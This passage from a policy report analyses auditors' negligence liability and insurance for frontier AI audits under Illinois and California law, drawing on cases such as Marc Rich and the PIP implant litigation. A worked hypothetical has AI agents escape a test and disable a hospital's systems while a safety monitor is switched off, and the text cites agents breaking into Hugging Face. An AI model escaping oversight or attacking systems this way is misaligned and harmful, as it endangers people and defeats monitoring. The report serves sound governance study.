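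### How earlier certifiers fared in court

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. She slipped on her kitchen floor and sued the publisher, Hearst, claiming the shoes were dangerously slippery. The appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst had used the seal to encourage sales for its own profit, so it had to take reasonable care before awarding it. But the court rejected liability without fault, and it read the seal as covering only the general design and materials, so Hearst would not have been liable for a defect in a single pair.

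The English case *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1995) began with a crack in the hull of a cargo ship, the *Nicholas H*. A surveyor from a classification society, an organisation that inspects ships against safety rules, first called for permanent repairs. After the shipowners objected, he let the ship sail with temporary ones. These failed, and the ship sank with its cargo. The cargo's owners recovered part of their loss from the shipowners and sued the society for the rest.

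The House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable, but still found no duty of care. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who normally had insurance. A duty would have disturbed this division and added another layer of insurance and litigation. The court also worried that societies working for safety at sea would become defensive and turn away risky ships.

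Three years later, the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Perrett v. Collins* (1998). An amateur had built a light aircraft from a kit but fitted a gearbox that didn't suit the propeller. An inspector from the Popular Flying Association certified the aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed on a test flight with a passenger aboard. The court held that the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care, even though the association also worked in the public interest. The aircraft couldn't lawfully have flown without the certificate, and passengers are among the people such inspections protect.

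The longest dispute followed the French implant fraud mentioned earlier. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), collapsed in 2010, which left its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, as one of the few solvent parties to sue.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that it should have inspected the implants, checked PIP's business records or visited without warning. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to do any of these things, but had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court accepted that certifiers' work was meant to protect patients and left the conditions for compensation to national law.

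Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June, because nothing had alerted TÜV to the fraud. In 2020 the court took a wider view of duty in a separate claim by a health insurer. It held that the rules on certifiers protect patients and that a certifier who breaks them can be liable, then sent the case back to a lower court.

A French court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent. The women's lawyers had long argued that comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its implant sales would have exposed the fraud. Litigation continued after the Paris judgment, so anyone relying on it should check for later rulings.

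### Why some claimants won

*Marc Rich* and *Perrett* came out differently mainly because of who suffered. The cargo owners in *Marc Rich* lost insured property and had a claim against the shipowners under rules that both industries understood, while the passenger in *Perrett* was physically hurt and had no such arrangement. Control over the danger doesn't explain the results, because the surveyor had about as much practical power to keep the ship in port as the inspector had to keep the aircraft on the ground.

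Bodily injury helps a claimant establish a duty, but Schmitt, who was also injured, lost on breach because the German courts could not identify any warning that TÜV had ignored. The French claimants did better by pointing to records that a more vigilant certifier would have compared. A victim of a badly audited AI model will therefore need to know in some detail what the auditor agreed to check and what it saw.

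### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that monitoring software will watch its AI agents and stop any unauthorised attack. The agents run on 100 groups of computers. In June 2028 an engineer switches off the software on five groups and forgets to turn it back on. In November an auditor finishes the Illinois audit and reports no material deviation. In March 2029, agents on one of the five groups escape a test and disable a hospital's patient records and drug-dispensing machines. Three patients die, and their families sue the auditor.

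To show that the auditor owed them a duty, the families would start with the purpose of the audit. The Illinois act is about catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The auditor's lawyers would point out that three deaths fall well short of the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

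That defence is weaker than it looks, because a framework must also cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that kills one person. Whatever the framework covers, a court hearing a negligence claim would consider what the auditor should have foreseen. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026, an auditor would find it hard to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

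The families must then meet one of the three conditions in section 324A. The monitor was off before the auditor arrived, so the audit probably didn't increase the risk. The auditor didn't take over the running of the monitor either. The families' best chance is the third condition, reliance. It is probably met if minutes show that managers cancelled their own inspection of the monitor because the audit had found nothing wrong. If the managers published the report and then ignored it, the condition probably isn't met, which has the odd result that an auditor is less likely to be liable when its client ignores the audit.

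An accounting firm might have a further defence under the Illinois statute that restricts claims against accountants by non-clients, because the statute is not expressly limited to financial loss. If legislators renew it beyond 2028, a firm could try to use it against the families, who would reply that the legislature had financial statements in mind.

**Breach.** The act requires a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, so an auditor that read the monitoring policy but never checked whether the monitors were running would have a weak defense. An auditor that checked some of them would have a stronger one, particularly if the developer had given it a list that omitted the five faulty groups. Illinois courts can treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. But without settled auditing standards for this work, the families may struggle to show what standard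 the auditor breached.

To prove causation, the families must show that a careful audit would probably have prevented the deaths. Suppose five of the 100 groups were faulty, and the auditor checked only three groups and missed the fault. If reasonable care required checking 20 groups at random, a careful auditor would have had a 68 percent chance of finding at least one faulty group. If it required only ten, the chance would have been 42 percent. Detection is more likely than not only in the first case, so the lack of a professional standard affects causation as well as breach.

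Finding the fault would not have been enough, since an auditor can't order the developer to fix it. If there was a 70 percent chance that the developer would have repaired the monitor before March, the overall chance falls from 68 percent to about 48 percent. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but the auditor's lawyers would make the point. The families could respond by citing the developer's record of fixing earlier faults promptly.

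Even if the families won, a jury would probably put most of the blame on the developer. In Illinois, a defendant less than 25 percent at fault generally pays only its own share of damages other than medical costs. If those damages came to $30 million and the jury put the auditor's fault at 10 percent, the auditor would owe $3 million of them, almost twice the $1.6 million fee assumed earlier for the audit.

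### How the scope of the work changes the claim

The same attack could lead to very different claims, depending on what the developer hired the auditor or evaluator to do.

| Agreed work | Strength of the families' claim |
|---|---|
| Confirm that managers signed a monthly review of the monitors | Weak. The signatures were there, and nobody asked the auditor to test the monitors |
| Perform the full Illinois audit, including internal controls | Arguable. The monitor was within the scope, but the families must prove reliance, breach and causation |
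| Test before release how well the model can hack | Weak if the test was sound. Stronger if it missed an ability and the developer relaxed its monitoring as a result |
| Approve each new use of agents, with power to refuse | Strongest. The developer couldn't have run the agents without approval, as in *Perrett* |

In the first row, the narrow scope protects the auditor only if everyone describes the work accurately. The Illinois act requires more than a check of signatures, so an auditor that presented this work as the annual audit would have trouble arguing later that it had promised only to check signatures.

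The last row creates a problem for policy. The licensed verifiers that California's panel recommended might gain real influence over what a developer does, which would make them more useful but also easier to sue. An auditor worried about lawsuits would prefer the arrangement in the first row, so a law meant to produce thorough audits has to set a minimum scope.

### What SB 1047 and the Illinois act say about auditors

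The vetoed SB 1047 was the stricter of the two on auditors. As passed by the California Legislature, it would have barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports. For violations of most of the audit rules, the state attorney general could have sought a civil penalty from an auditor who acted intentionally or recklessly, but usually not from one who was merely careless.

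The mistaken cross-reference in the penalty clause would have done little harm, because a knowing lie is also an intentional violation. The amounts were a bigger problem, because the limits of $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones referred only to the section on operators of computing clusters. Read literally, the clause set only one limit for auditors, which was $10 million for a group of related violations.

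The bill did not let injured people sue under it, but it preserved their rights under other laws. It also listed factors that a court should treat as "relevant but not conclusive" in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as how closely the developer had followed its safety protocol. SB 813 later used similar wording.

Under the Illinois act, the state could fine a developer for failing to have a proper audit, but auditors face no penalty, even if they do the work badly.

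The act creates no private right to sue, so the hospital families couldn't sue under it. They could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because another section preserves rights and remedies under existing law. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), New York's RAISE Act also expressly rules out private suits, while California's SB 53 has no comparable wording.

Families who did sue would need evidence, and the Illinois act makes some of it hard to obtain. The unredacted report and any audit working papers that reach the state are exempt from public records requests, so the families would have to ask a court to order disclosure. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The act sets no retention period for the auditor's working papers, which would show how many monitors the auditor had checked.

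### How SB 813 moved away from immunity

California's SB 813 originally offered developers a much stronger incentive to hire auditors. Under the March 2025 version, the state would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that this defence would protect careless companies. In its example, a firm notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the firm or the software's developer. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win business, and noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, considered itself one of the few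 organisations likely to qualify as certifiers.

The wording was even broader than the committee's example suggests, because the defence applied to any civil action over injuries caused by an AI model, without specifying who could use it. A certifier sued for approving a dangerous model might have cited its own certificate as a defence.

Supporters reasonably wanted to encourage companies to meet up-to-date standards. A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that the bill would do this, and that the technology was changing too fast for traditional regulators. Developers have little reason to volunteer for a demanding audit if it gives them no legal benefit. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a developer can already tell a court that it followed good standards, and objected to a rule that would protect the developer even if the standards were bad. Their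 argument is stronger, because if a certificate guarantees immunity, developers have reason to seek the one that is easiest to get.

The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A claimant could rebut it with evidence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this version in May 2025. The summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) doesn't list the presumption, so it seems to have been dropped by June 2026.

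In the final law, reproduced by GovBuddy, an audit performed to a standard that the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim over harm from an AI system. If the hospital were in California and the audit met such a standard, the three versions would have affected the families' claim against the developer as follows:

| Version | Effect on the claim against the developer |
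|---|---|
| March 2025: complete defence | The families lose if the model was certified when the patients died, unless they prove intentional misconduct |
| May 2025: presumption of reasonable care | The court starts by presuming that the developer was careful, and the families answer with proof that the monitor was off |
| Final law: relevant evidence | The court considers the audit along with everything else, including the monitor |

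A law firm's commentary on Mondaq calls the meaning of the final phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Developers will probably use it that way, but the text refers to the fact that someone performed an audit, whatever the audit found, and doesn't say that an audit can only help them. If the auditor had reported the broken monitor in November and the developer had left it off until March, the families would use the report against the developer before the jury.

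The rule covers claims that a defendant caused harm by developing, modifying or using an AI system, which describes developers and their customers much better than auditors. Under another clause, the law does not create liability solely because someone failed to follow one of the state's standards. An auditor would therefore not be liable just for skipping a recommended check, though a claimant could still try to use the omission as evidence of carelessness.

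Some of the industry groups that opposed California's auditor registry wanted auditors to face more legal risk. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. The registry law doesn't specify when an injured person can sue.

### Claims so far

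None of the cases described here involved an AI auditor or evaluator. CalMatters reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, but that case is against a developer. A ruling on whether OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented the attacks could help someone who later sues an auditor, because it would show what a court expects people in the industry to know. Anyone assessing an auditor's legal risk should also search court records for newer claims, including settled ones, since a settlement can be expensive for an auditor without setting a precedent.

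## Insuring the auditor

Even an auditor that wins a case like the hospital families' has to pay its lawyers. Most professional firms pass that cost, and any damages, to an insurer under a professional indemnity policy, which covers claims that a professional's negligent work caused loss. Americans call it professional liability or errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. If the auditor is small, most of the money that victims can collect from it may come from this policy.

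### How the cover works

A policy names the firm and usually covers its partners and employees. Coverage for contractors is less certain. If an accounting firm brings in a freelance biologist, its policy may cover a lawsuit against the firm over her mistake but not a lawsuit against her. Illinois lets auditors qualify through contractors, so each contractor should find out before work starts whose policy covers them.

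Nearly all professional indemnity policies are **claims-made**, which means a claim is covered by the policy in force when somebody makes it, not the one in force when the auditor made the mistake. In the hospital example, the auditor finished its work in November 2028 and the attack came in March 2029. Illinois normally gives injured people two years to sue, so the families might wait until February 2031, and the auditor would need a policy in force then.

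That policy also needs an early enough **retroactive date**, because it doesn't cover work done before that date. If the auditor changed insurers in January 2030 and the new insurer set the retroactive date to the start of its own policy, the 2028 audit would not be covered. An auditor that closed in 2030 would need **run-off cover** (an "extended reporting period" in American policies), which pays claims made after the last policy ends.

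The auditor can protect itself by telling its insurer about the attack in March 2029. Most policies assign a later claim to the year in which the auditor reported the circumstances behind it. Waiting is risky because the next insurer will usually exclude problems the auditor already knew about.

Many American policies also count defence costs towards the limit. If the limit is $5 million and the lawyers cost $1 million, the families can collect at most $4 million from the policy. British policies more often pay defence costs in addition to the limit.

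**Aggregation** rules determine whether several claims share one policy limit. Suppose the policy pays up to $5 million per claim and $10 million a year, and the three families and the hospital all sue. Most policies treat claims from the same or related errors as one claim, so all four would share one $5 million limit.

It is harder to say how a policy would treat one flawed sampling method that the auditor used at four developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that such disputes depend on the meaning of words like "event" and "cause". Billions of dollars in insurance payouts once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The paper suggests that AI insurance policies should specify what makes losses related. An auditor's policy could state whether a faulty method used for several clients counts as one error or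 several.

### Checking a policy before signing

The first term to check is the definition of professional services, because the policy covers only work that falls within it. An accounting firm's policy may list accounting, auditing and tax work, and an insurer could argue that trying to make a model write malware is none of these. Some definitions cover only work done for a fee, which could exclude METR's unpaid report on OpenAI's agents. A suitable definition would include testing AI models, auditing their developers and publishing the results, paid or unpaid.

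The auditor should also look for a bodily injury exclusion. Professional policies often have one, because insurers expect the firm's general liability policy to cover injuries. But general liability policies for professional firms often exclude professional services, so both policies could exclude the hospital families' claim. Some insurers sell "contingent bodily injury" cover to fill this gap. A frontier auditor needs it more than most accountants do, because the purpose of its audit is to prevent deaths.

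A cyber exclusion may remove cover for any loss from unauthorised access to a computer system, whoever owns the system, which would include losses from the attack on the hospital. The auditor could ask the insurer to limit the exclusion to break-ins to the auditor's own systems, and buy a separate cyber policy for those.

War exclusions can cover more than armed conflict. Trout and colleagues describe how cyber insurers came to exclude attacks by nation states and failures of critical infrastructure, often after bad experiences. If a foreign government stole a model that an auditor had reported as well protected, and used it against a power grid, the auditor's insurer might cite either exclusion to deny the claim. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported an updated war exclusion and a new punitive damages exclusion for general liability policies, both proposed to take effect in January 2026.

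The last exclusion on the list is for liability assumed by contract. Insurers generally cover what the auditor would owe by law even without the contract, and exclude anything more that it promised to pay. A developer's standard supplier terms might require the auditor to reimburse every loss connected with the audit, even if the auditor wasn't careless. An auditor that signs them takes on liability that its policy probably won't cover.

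Insurance policies usually forbid the insured to admit liability without the insurer's consent, which could delay corrections to an audit. An auditor that discovers it checked the wrong version of a model ought to tell the developer and correct its report at once, so it should get the insurer to agree in advance that factual corrections don't count as admissions.

### What the new AI exclusions cover

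Many older policies don't mention AI, so they neither include nor exclude the risk. Insurers call this "silent cover", and since 2025 they have been writing exclusions to remove it. The best known come from W. R. Berkley, an insurer that wrote its own, and Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office. That office writes standard policy forms for American insurers and is also known as ISO, but is unrelated to the body behind ISO/IEC 42001.

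| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
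| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, E&O, and fiduciary liability | Claims based on the use, deployment or development of AI |

None of the Verisk forms belongs in a professional indemnity policy, though CG 40 47 would widen the gap in cover for the hospital families by also excluding their claims from the auditor's general liability policy. Berkley's exclusion is the greater danger because it would make an E&O policy close to worthless to an AI auditor. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, it applies to AI use or development "by any person or entity", so a client's AI would trigger it even if the auditor used none. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that it extends to breaches of any legal duty concerning the use of AI.

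It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. One of the people who wrote Verisk's forms told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Trout and colleagues say that American regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms filed, but approval only allows an insurer to use a form. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, lists AIG, Great American and Berkley among the insurers that sought approval to limit their AI liability.

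Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. That is hard to reconcile with research by the broker Willis, cited by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, that professional liability insurers had moved by January 2026 to either express AI cover or absolute exclusions. They could both be true if the change was mostly confined to professional policies, in which case auditors face it sooner than most businesses do. Trout works for AIUC, which insures AI agents, and Rosanes notes that critics see a commercial interest in the company's warnings.

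Even a policy with no explicit AI exclusion may limit an auditor's cover for AI-related claims. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through changed definitions or application questions.

### New products, mostly for other people

Insurers also now sell AI cover, but almost all of it protects companies that build or use AI products. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched with $15 million from investors. In February 2026, AIUC issued what TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) calls the first policy for an AI agent. The policy covers ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, for data leaks and for financial losses from its agent's false statements, but it would not pay for a mistake by the company's auditor.

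Other products have the same limitation. Armilla, which sells cover backed by the Lloyd's of London market, offers limits of $25 million or more per organisation, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. According to Reinsurance News, this cover pays for losses from how a model behaves, such as inaccurate outputs. Testudo, another Lloyd's-backed business, planned its policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI, and Big I reported that Testudo would not yet insure developers.

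An auditor's better prospect is an ordinary professional policy that expressly covers AI. Counterpart has added such wording to policies for small professional firms, according to Insurance Innovation Reporter's *Counterpart Expands AI Coverage in Liability Products*. Embroker's *E&O Insurance for AI Consultants*, a broker's marketing guide, describes the product closest in name. The guide discusses claims by clients that advice on an AI project was flawed or incomplete. A developer's claim against its auditor would be much more like these than a claim by a stranger injured by a model would be. None of these products is designed for frontier audits, so an auditor will probably have to negotiate its own wording through a specialist broker.

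### A fee, a limit and a billion-dollar loss

A rough calculation shows how much of the risk an ordinary policy would carry. Nobody has claims figures for this work, so every number below is an assumption:

- The audit fee is $1.6 million.
- The auditor is a nonprofit with $3 million in reserves and a $5 million policy limit that includes defence costs.
- There is a 2 percent chance of an ordinary claim, such as a dispute with the developer, costing $2 million with lawyers.
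- There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a court finds the auditor 10 percent at fault for a $1 billion disaster, so that its share is $100 million.

Ordinary claims cost an average of $40,000 per audit (2% × $2 million). Disasters cost an average of $100,000 (0.1% × $100 million), but the insurer pays at most $5 million for each, so its average cost is only $5,000. If insurers pay out 60 cents of each dollar of premium, they would charge about $75,000 to cover both, less than 5 percent of the fee.

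The policy is affordable because it covers almost none of the losses from a disaster. If one happened and the defence cost $1 million, the insurer would have $4 million left for victims. With all of its reserves, the nonprofit could pay $7 million of the $100 million it owed. Even if an insurer sold an auditor the largest limit that Trout and colleagues found for separate AI policies, $50 million, it would cover only half of the auditor's share.

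In Illinois, the victims could usually collect the rest from the developer, because a defendant who is at least 25 percent at fault is generally liable for all the damages. The auditor's inability to pay therefore hurts victims most when the developer can't pay either, which is more likely after a larger disaster.

A cap in the auditor's contract limits only the client's claim, but a cap in a statute could limit everyone's claims. Suppose a law limited an auditor's total liability, including liability for injuries, to ten times its fee, or $16 million. The cap would affect a large accounting firm that could pay the whole $100 million very differently from the nonprofit.

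| Rule | Nonprofit pays | Large firm pays | Left for the victims or the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $7 million | $100 million | $93 million or nothing |
| $16 million cap | $7 million | $16 million | $93 million or $84 million |
| The same cap, plus compulsory cover for all of it | $16 million | $16 million | $84 million |

The cap by itself takes $84 million from the large firm's victims and gives the nonprofit's victims nothing, because the nonprofit's lack of money already limits what it pays. Compulsory cover is what helps them. (The last row assumes that the insurer pays defence costs on top.)

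### Who has to be insured

| Auditor or assessor | Insurance duty |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies under the EU AI Act | Article 31 requires "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself |
| Certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Must assess their risks and have adequate arrangements, such as insurance or reserves |
| Chartered accountants in public practice in England | ICAEW requires indemnity insurance and sets minimum amounts and wording |
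| Accounting firms in California that are limited liability partnerships | Must hold $1 million to $5 million of cover, depending on size, or show other means of paying |
| Auditors on California's registry, and IVOs | No insurance duty among the filing requirements or the statutory criteria |
| Auditors under the Illinois act | None among the conditions on competence, financial interests, fees and method |

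The AI Act's insurance requirement won't apply to frontier audits, because notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models. In Illinois and California, then, an accounting firm may carry insurance because its profession's rules require it, while an evaluator doing the same audit may carry none.

California could require IVOs to show proof of financial responsibility without new legislation. CalMatters' summary of SB 813 doesn't mention insurance, but the agency has to write criteria for IVOs and can go beyond the statutory list. It could add this requirement before the statutory deadline of 1 January 2028, or by May 2027 if it keeps to Governor Newsom's faster timetable.

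Regulators should copy the English approach of regulating a policy's wording as well as its amount. A policy with Berkley's exclusion would satisfy a California rule that required only "$5 million of professional liability insurance." The territory a policy covers also matters. The manufacturer in the French breast implant scandal had insurance that covered only harm in France. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German patient could not use the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination to challenge that limit.

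### Paying victims and keeping auditors careful

A policy on auditors' liability should get victims compensated and give auditors a reason to do the work properly. These aims often conflict, because the surest way to compensate victims is to spread the cost, and an auditor that bears little of the cost has less reason to avoid mistakes.

**Minimum cover** works reasonably well for small disasters. The three hospital families would have some insurance money to claim, provided the rules required bodily injury cover and run-off cover. It can also keep auditors careful if the insurer charges careless ones more and makes each auditor pay the first part of any claim. But insurers might refuse to sell the required policy, and Illinois developers would then be legally required to hire auditors who couldn't lawfully work. A state could reduce that risk by starting with a low minimum and accepting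 other security, such as a bank guarantee.

**Pools** could pay much larger claims, but only if developers fund them. Eight audits at $1.6 million each bring in $12.8 million a year. A 10 percent levy on those fees would take 78 years to raise $100 million, before interest. Eight developers paying $25 million a year each would raise it in six months. Trout and colleagues favour a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, in which frontier developers would insure one another. They cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, through which nuclear power companies insure and help police one another. Sharing losses gives companies a reason to monitor each other. But if the same mutual approved the auditors, developers would jointly control who could audit them, and they all benefit from audits that are quick and cheap.

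**State backstops** are the only option for the largest losses. Trout and colleagues describe how the Price-Anderson Act divides liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs them. They prefer this model to the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy and link to evidence of increased risk-taking. A government that promises to pay can demand safety measures in return, but it has to be willing to enforce them against companies it has promised to rescue.

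Trout and colleagues also discuss **exclusive liability**, in which the law makes one party liable for a type of harm and shields the others from victims' claims. The developer is the obvious choice for catastrophic harm, because it controls the model and has far more money than an auditor. Victims wouldn't have to prove what a careful auditor would have found, and small evaluators could take the work without risking closure.

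The objection is that a shielded auditor might stop being careful. In financial audits, the SEC does not regard an accountant as independent if the client has promised to pay claims over the accountant's own negligence, because that promise weakens the accountant's incentive to be objective. A statutory shield doesn't depend on the client's favour, but it weakens the incentive in the same way.

For a small auditor, though, unlimited liability adds little incentive to be careful. The nonprofit in the example loses everything at $7 million, so a further $93 million of liability doesn't deter it any more. The best combination is probably to make the developer liable to victims of a catastrophe, require it to insure or join a pool, and let the developer or the pool recover a fixed amount from a careless auditor. The auditor would insure most of that amount and pay the rest itself. The threat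 of losing its licence could then deter it more than a judgment it could never pay. Because this limit would spare a large accounting firm damages it could have paid, legislators should set the fixed amount higher for firms that can afford it.

### Could insurers screen auditors?

Trout and colleagues argue that AI assurance firms have too little money at stake in the risks they assess, and that insurers could correct this because they lose money when an assessment is wrong. The history of electrical testing supports their argument. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment that was causing fires, and its mark became, in practice, a requirement for getting insurance.

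This argument works better for an insurer of developers, which has a large stake in whether the model is safe, than for an insurer of auditors, which stops paying at the policy limit. In the example, ordinary disputes make up $40,000 of the auditor's insurer's $45,000 average cost per audit, so it would care most about clear contracts and good records. Those are worth having, but an auditor could have both and still accept a badly designed weapons test.

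Insurers may also be poor judges of AI risk. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. This is weak evidence at best, because the surveys asked different people different questions and a company can manage AI risk adequately without having a mature way of governing agents.

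Even a good underwriter will have too little data. If eight developers are each audited once a year, there will be 40 audits after five years. Forty audits without a claim would be consistent with a true claim rate as high as about 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In the example, that rate would raise the average cost of ordinary claims from $40,000 to $140,000. An underwriter could learn almost nothing from the same record about a 1 in 1,000 disaster. Claims also arrive late, and by then the models and the methods of testing them will have changed.

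Insurers could learn faster by collecting records of mistakes that never led to a claim. Pooled records of malpractice claims against American anaesthetists helped the profession find safer practices, and Trout and colleagues want a shared database of AI incidents that includes near misses. For auditors, the useful entries would be cases in which a later test or incident contradicted a clean report, along with what the auditor checked and how long it spent. Lawyers will often advise against contributing, because anyone who sues could use an honest account of a missed fault as evidence. A law that kept these submissions, but not the underlying audit records, out of court would remove much of that objection.

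Insurers could also pay for the hidden-ability test suggested earlier for evaluators, and charge lower premiums to those who pass. One round with 20 evaluators would produce more evidence about who misses dangerous abilities than two years of waiting for lawsuits.

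## Why large accounting firms have hesitated to sign

The four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the "Big Four"), have more to lose from a bad frontier audit than a small evaluator does, because they have more money and insurance would cover so little of a disaster. But the evidence that they have hesitated is thin. It consists mainly of one EY executive's remarks in June 2025 and the lack of general news coverage of any signed opinion on a frontier developer's risk governance. Such an opinion could still exist, because firms often give these reports only to the client.

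### What the firms offer

Most of these firms' AI services are for companies that use AI. In August, Deloitte (2026) announced a wider range of "AI Controls and Assurance" services for organisations that want to adopt AI. A year earlier, Deloitte, EY and PwC had said they were preparing to assess whether AI systems, such as those in self-driving cars, perform as intended (Kissin, 2025).

| Service | Example | What the client gets |
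|---|---|---|
| Advice | EY writes for boards of AI companies; Deloitte redesigns controls | Recommendations |
| Readiness review | Deloitte assesses how ready a company is to meet a standard | A list of gaps |
| Test of one tool | PwC's UK firm checks whether a client's chatbot answers accurately | Findings about that tool |
| Certification | Deloitte advertises expertise in certifications | Help with a certificate, or the certificate itself |
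| System-control report | Deloitte advertises expertise in SOC reports | A signed opinion on controls over matters such as security |
| Assurance on an AI system | Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing this in June 2025 | A signed opinion on whether the system works as intended |

The firms clearly want AI work. Kissin compares it to assurance on companies' environmental and social figures, which had already brought them new revenue.

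### Reasons that accountants have given

Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in the UK, told Kissin that a firm could face large liabilities if an AI product it had assured did not work as expected. Morgan added that a model that keeps developing is hard to vouch for because it may react differently to the same situation. Morgan said that neither EY nor its three main rivals were ready to give "complete assurance" over a model.

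Those remarks are 18 months old and concern whether a model works. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company kept its promises during a past year, so later changes in a model's behaviour matter much less. Liability is a concern for either kind of opinion.

Accountants have also complained about unsettled criteria in audits of online platforms. When the EU was drafting its rules for these audits, the accounting firm Forvis Mazars wanted to postpone one requirement until the second year, by which time it expected platforms and auditors to share an understanding of the criteria.

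*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the Illinois law has a similar problem, because nobody can meaningfully audit a promise that a developer "may" seek outside advice. The paper comes from a university centre rather than accountants, but its argument matches the accounting profession's test for suitable criteria.

### Reasons that others infer

**Scarce expertise** is a plausible reason, but the firms haven't publicly given it as their reason for turning down frontier audits. The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026) describes a Financial Times analysis of more than 50,000 advertisements in six countries. Jobs requiring AI skills rose from less than 2 percent of the firms' postings in 2022 to almost 7 percent in 2025, when audit jobs made up just under 3 percent. But the jobs that called for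 experience of both auditing and AI were mostly for people to build AI tools for the firms' own audits. Someone who builds software to spot fraud in accounts may know a lot about machine learning without knowing how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

Conflicts with existing clients limit which developers a firm can audit. EY audited the 2024 accounts of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and Deloitte audited Microsoft's, according to the companies' annual reports. Companies can change auditors, so their latest filings may name different firms. Anthropic's registration statement should also identify its auditor, because it has to include audited accounts.

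Auditing a company's accounts doesn't by itself prevent a firm from signing an opinion on the company's safety. US rules bar the auditor of a listed company from designing its financial systems or acting as its management, but allow many other assurance services if the company's audit committee approves. EY, which audits Google's accounts, could therefore probably sign a safety opinion on Google. It did similar work when it audited YouTube's compliance with EU platform rules, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

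Consulting is a bigger obstacle. Deloitte said in August that it works with leading technology providers to build controls into AI products. If it did that for a frontier developer, it couldn't later give an independent opinion on the same controls. A firm may also prefer consulting because it can pay well and doesn't require a public opinion, though no firm has said so.

**Fear for their reputation** is the hardest reason to test. According to Kissin, the firms hope to win AI work with the reputations they built in financial auditing. If they gave a developer a clean report and a catastrophe followed, the rest of their business could suffer. This fear is inferred from the firms' position, and they have not stated it themselves.

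Another possible reason is that few developers have asked. Illinois doesn't require an audit until 2028. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes Anthropic and OpenAI turning to small evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed the Illinois bill, said people broadly expected developers to be able to use the Big Four, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. He was describing what the law would permit, so his remark doesn't show that any firm had agreed to do audits.

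The White House accord should soon provide better evidence, because its signatories are due to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. If they all choose evaluators, that alone won't show whether the accountants refused or the developers never approached them.

### What happened when the firms audited online platforms

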